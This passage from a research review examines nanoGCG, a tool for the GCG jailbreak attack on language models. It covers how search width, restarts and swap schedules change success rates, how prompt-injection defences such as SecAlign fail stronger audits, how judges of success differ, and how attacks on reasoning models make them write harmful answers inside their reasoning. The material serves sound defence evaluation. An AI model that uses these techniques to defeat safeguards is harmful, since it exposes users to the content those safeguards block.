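Wang, Fu and colleagues tested the effect of search width by running 500 steps on Llama-3-8B with 16, 32 and 64 candidates per step. The runs took 40, 73 and 141 minutes, and the success rates were 50%, 54% and 62%. The test used only 50 requests, so the widest search succeeded on six more than the narrowest. The success rate had a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points across three repeated runs at a width of 64, so the trend is plausible but not firmly established. All three widths are far below 512, where the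 gain from more candidates could be smaller.

Restarts and the swap schedule can matter far more. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained to reason before it answers, Wang, Yin and colleagues succeeded 4% of the time with plain nanoGCG. When they let nanoGCG restart up to five times and adjusted the number of swaps during the run, the success rate rose to 86%. The average time per test case grew by less than 40%, from 5,535 seconds to 7,627. A paper could describe either result as a test "with nanoGCG", but the two would give readers opposite impressions of the model.

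Even the number of measurements can be misleading. When the token filter drops 54.7% of candidates, a default run measures about 58,000 instead of 128,000. With probe sampling at R = 8 and GPT-2's typical agreement with Llama 2, the target model would measure only about 67 candidates per step, or 17,000 in 250 steps, before any filtering. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, that setting was no weaker than plain GCG, because the draft model had already evaluated all the others.

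To compare two tests fairly, a reader needs to know their settings and how much computation each one used. *AdversariaLLM* describes automatically recording the number of model runs, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations, with separate records for finding a string and for generating replies with it. nanoGCG's documentation doesn't mention recording the time or how many candidates passed the filter, so testers have to log those themselves.

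## How is it used as a baseline, and how far can its results be trusted?

Citations don't show how many researchers use nanoGCG. In its documentation, Gray Swan AI asks users to cite the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, which people also cite when they run that paper's original code or the copy of GCG in HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests.

Papers that name the library provide better evidence. Ben-Tov and Sharif call it "a popular standalone implementation" and checked their own code against it. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that combines planting false documents in a database with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model will process. Its prompt-only baseline is a suffix from nanoGCG. Yang and colleagues used the library to test a protected model. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that disables refusals from inside the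 model, but it used HarmBench's version of GCG as a baseline instead of nanoGCG.

| Paper | Program | Model | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PIDP-Attack* | nanoGCG | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 250 steps, 512 candidates, 256 tokens per position (the defaults) |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | nanoGCG | Gemma-3-12B-it | 500 steps |
| Yang and colleagues | nanoGCG | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence | One optional change at a time, often for thousands of steps |
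| Kim, Jin and colleagues | HarmBench | Gemma-3-1B-it | 500 steps, 512 candidates, stopping at a loss of 0.05 |

Papers use the label "GCG" for runs of very different lengths, so the label alone gives a reader very little information. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* reports GCG runs of 25 steps, while *Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports runs of up to 4,000.

Besides PandaGuard's module and the fork that searches for highly rated replies, there is a fork for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

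### Does the default search work properly?

nanoGCG seems to implement the default GCG algorithm correctly. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran nanoGCG and their own GCG code on 15 harmful requests with three random seeds each. The final loss averaged 0.63 for nanoGCG and 0.60 for their version, a difference much smaller than the variation between tasks. Their version reached a lower loss in 25 of the 45 paired runs, about what chance would give. It also ran about 2.5 times faster, partly because nanoGCG repeatedly clears the GPU's memory cache while it adjusts the batch size. The comparison covers only the default algorithm, and it can't detect a mistake that both programs share.

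Averages hide large differences between suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each aimed at a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Some of that spread is artificial, because the collection came from only 300 runs and includes suffixes from their intermediate steps. Still, a tester who keeps one suffix from one run could easily get an unusually weak or strong one.

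### A low score does not show that a defence is sound

Yang and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. Both fine-tune a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in the data. SecAlign's developers had reported GCG success rates of 0% and 1% on two models.

Each test prompt contained a user's task, some data, an injected instruction to print the word "Hacked", and the suffix. An attack worked if the reply began with that word, so there was no harmful content to judge. Yang and colleagues compared GCG with a stronger audit of their own, which draws on versions of the model saved during the defence's training. They gave plain GCG either the usual 500 steps or as many steps as the audit had used on the same prompt:

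| Defence | Model | Plain GCG, 500 steps | Plain GCG, audit's step budget | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 32% | 32% | 84% |

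Every figure comes from 50 prompts. Plain GCG succeeded on 98% to 100% of them when the model had no defence, so the search was working. The audit broke SecAlign on Llama-3 for 44 of the 50 prompts, although the defence looks strong when judged by plain GCG alone.

Yang and colleagues then ran nanoGCG against that same defended Llama-3 model, turning on one optional change at a time:

| Attack | Step budget | Prompts broken, out of 50 | ASR |
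|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 500 | 3 | 6% |
| Plain GCG | Same as audit | 6 | 12% |
| nanoGCG with a buffer of 16 | Same as audit | 1 | 2% |
| nanoGCG with mellowmax | Same as audit | 5 | 10% |
| nanoGCG with multi-position swaps | Same as audit | 8 | 16% |
| Audit | | 44 | 88% |

The 12% success rate is a fairer baseline for the nanoGCG results than the 6% from the 500-step run, which they used, because the nanoGCG runs had the larger step budget. Compared with the 12% baseline, multi-position swaps broke two more prompts, mellowmax one fewer and the buffer five fewer. The buffer's poor result fits with its tendency to get the search stuck, but with 50 prompts, chance could explain any of these differences. The 95% confidence interval for a 12% success rate runs from about 6% to 24%.

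The multi-position runs followed Haize Labs' advice, with three swaps per step, then two, then one. Yang and colleagues left out probe sampling because they found no suitable draft model for Llama-3. They also did not test the changes in combination.

*Claudini* (2026) gives some support for multi-position swaps. It scores attack methods on five undefended models, and lower scores are better. Plain GCG averaged 4.43, probe sampling 4.10 and a multi-position variant 3.88. The variant beat plain GCG on four of the five models, but never by more than about one standard deviation. A later method, I-GCG-LSGM, averaged 3.23. The paper tested other people's versions of these methods, so its figures don't measure nanoGCG's options directly.

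One objection to the audit is that it uses the saved versions, which an outside attacker would not have, so a defence could fail the audit and still hold up in practice. Yang and colleagues reply that the weaknesses are real, because they also broke the defended model without the saved versions and other researchers have since broken these defences with new attacks. The result also doesn't depend on the word "Hacked". On 20 prompts with varied injected instructions, the audit succeeded on 80% and plain GCG on 15%, with the same step limit.

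So a low nanoGCG score may mean only that this search failed. In *Snare*'s tests, going from 1,000 to 4,000 steps lowered GCG's average loss from 1.19 to 0.95, but the success rate stayed at 0%. This rules out an easy success for GCG from more computing time, but it is weak evidence about how a different attack would do. Against SecAlign on Qwen2, extra steps left plain GCG's success rate at 32%, while the audit reached 84%.

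In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general flaw in how researchers test defences. Most evaluations use a fixed list of attack strings or a weak search not designed for the defence. They want evaluators to test against attackers who adapt their strategy to the defence. An off-the-shelf nanoGCG run optimises against the defended model, which is better than replaying old strings, but its strategy stays the same whatever the defence does.

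### Weak baselines and faulty set-ups

A low score can also come from a badly configured search. Straznickas and colleagues got their sevenfold speedup just by tuning the 2023 default settings. A new attack may therefore beat GCG only because GCG was left at its defaults, especially if the new attack's developers tuned their own method. In defence papers, an untuned attack makes the defence look better. A fair comparison would give every method similar amounts of tuning and computation.

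Mistakes in the surrounding code can matter even more. Chat models expect a template, a fixed arrangement of markers around each message. Yang and colleagues found that the original code for testing StruQ and SecAlign computed the loss with one template and tested the finished suffix with another, so the suffix was optimized for a prompt that the model never received. When they repeated the tests, GCG's success rate on Mistral rose from a reported 15% to 88% against StruQ, and from 1% to 18% against SecAlign.

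The template probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because they also retrained the defences on different hardware. Their paper also gives two different figures for plain GCG's 500-step success rate against StruQ on Llama-3, 26% in one table and 42% in another.

*AdversariaLLM* describes similar faults across existing tools and model files: non-standard templates, wrong end-of-message markers, and templates that insert the current date, which can change a test's result from one day to the next. Generating replies in batches also changed them. With the usual method, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token replies were the same in a batch as when generated alone. The toolbox's own method raised this to 71%.

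The 2023 code and HarmBench use the same kind of token filter as nanoGCG, which checks the suffix without the text around it, so switching to one of them would not avoid the problem. The filter's effect on a nanoGCG test is predictable from how the tester enters the suffix. If the tester types the returned string into a prompt and generates a reply from the text, a suffix that depended on impossible tokens will usually fail, and the measured success rate will be too low. If the tester feeds in the optimised tokens directly, the test can count successes that nobody could reproduce by typing.

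Researchers also differ in which suffixes they test. A nanoGCG user could test the suffix from every step but would normally test only the one with the lowest loss. *AdversariaLLM* tests the current suffix at every step by default, and its main GCG comparison counts a prompt as broken if any of those attempts works. This will give a higher success rate from the same search, so the two kinds of rate are not comparable.

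### Who decides that an attack worked?

Testers have to judge for themselves whether a nanoGCG attack succeeded, so their methods vary. A common one is to look for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and count any reply without one as a success. This takes little compute, but it also counts nonsense, evasions and harmless answers as successes.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored GCG's results both ways, with refusal phrases and with GPT-4o as a judge of whether the reply was harmful. They ran each attack ten times, on harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set and on requests for harmful code:

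| Model | Requests | ASR by refusal phrases | ASR by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | not scored | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | not scored | 12.3% |

Judging by refusal phrases gave a success rate 17 to 31 percentage points higher. The choice of judge can also make a change to the attack look like an improvement. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG with more randomness, which raised the phrase-based rate on Llama-3.2-1B from 68.7% to 73.6% but made no clear difference when GPT-4o judged the outputs.

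They conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but their data aren't enough to establish this. The three models come from different developers, and GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so something other than size could explain the result. Each search also ran for only 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, about 8% of the 2023 budget. That may be enough to break a tiny model but far too little for one with 20 billion parameters.

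A judge model is usually better than a list of phrases, but two judges can rank the same attacks differently. Kim, Jin and colleagues used both Llama Guard 4, which classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and a language model that scored how fully a reply answered the harmful request, from 0 to 5. Under Llama Guard, GCG had an average success rate of 12.1% across four benchmarks, compared with 33.9% for a method that removes a "refusal direction" from the target model's internal state. Under the other judge, GCG scored slightly higher than that method, at 0.65 to 0.60.

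The same experiment shows why a test needs a run with no attack. When Kim, Jin and colleagues sent the requests unaltered, Llama Guard marked 6.7% of replies as unsafe. On one benchmark, SorryBench, the rate was 12.0% without an attack and 13.8% with GCG, so nearly all of GCG's apparent success there would have happened anyway. A random suffix is another useful control, because it shows whether adding any nonsense has the same effect. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* includes this control.

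### Reasoning models

GCG requires the position of the target string to be known in advance. In an ordinary chat model, that position is the start of the reply. A reasoning model writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning changes with every candidate suffix. To measure the loss on the answer itself, the search would have to generate new reasoning for each of 512 candidates at every step, instead of computing the target's probability in one pass.

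Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, judged this infeasible because the reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens. They put the target immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, so the search pushes the model to start answering where it should be reasoning. They tested this on 1.5-billion-parameter models they had trained to reason about safety. The target string also needs to be chosen with some care. For a set of requests that came without target strings, *ReasoningGuard* (2025) reports using one generic opening that promises step-by-step help as the target.

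When GCG attacked the reasoning of the main model that Kim, Tajwar and colleagues trained, 31% of replies never closed the reasoning section. Some replies switched to a refusal straight after the target string. In others, the model wrote a harmful answer in the reasoning section, closed it, and then gave a safe answer. Those replies counted as successful defences because the scoring covered only the text after the closing marker where there was one. That makes sense if users never see the reasoning, but if they do, the model has already given them the harmful answer.

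Checking for refusal phrases is an especially unreliable way to judge whether an attack on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded. Tan and colleagues did not use this method because the model rarely writes such phrases in its reasoning, so nearly every reply would have counted as a success.

Low scores on reasoning models are therefore especially suspect. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that more computation or a better target string could strengthen the attack. In the *FlashRT* tests, restarts and a changing number of swaps turned nanoGCG's near-failure on DeepSeek-R1-Distill into a high success rate.

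### Closed models

Researchers can't access a closed model's gradients, so they optimise suffixes on an open model and try them on the closed one. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) reports GCG results for closed models using suffixes optimised on Vicuna, an open model from 2023.

Such a test measures how well suffixes transfer from one model to another, not how well the closed model would withstand a direct search. If the two models differ enough, the suffixes will probably fail even if the closed model is vulnerable. Yang and colleagues found that suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on a defended Llama model. Plain GCG suffixes from a closely related Llama model also had a 0% success rate, but suffixes that the audit had found on that same related model worked on 64% of prompts. Reporting only the plain GCG transfer result would have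 made the defence look perfect.
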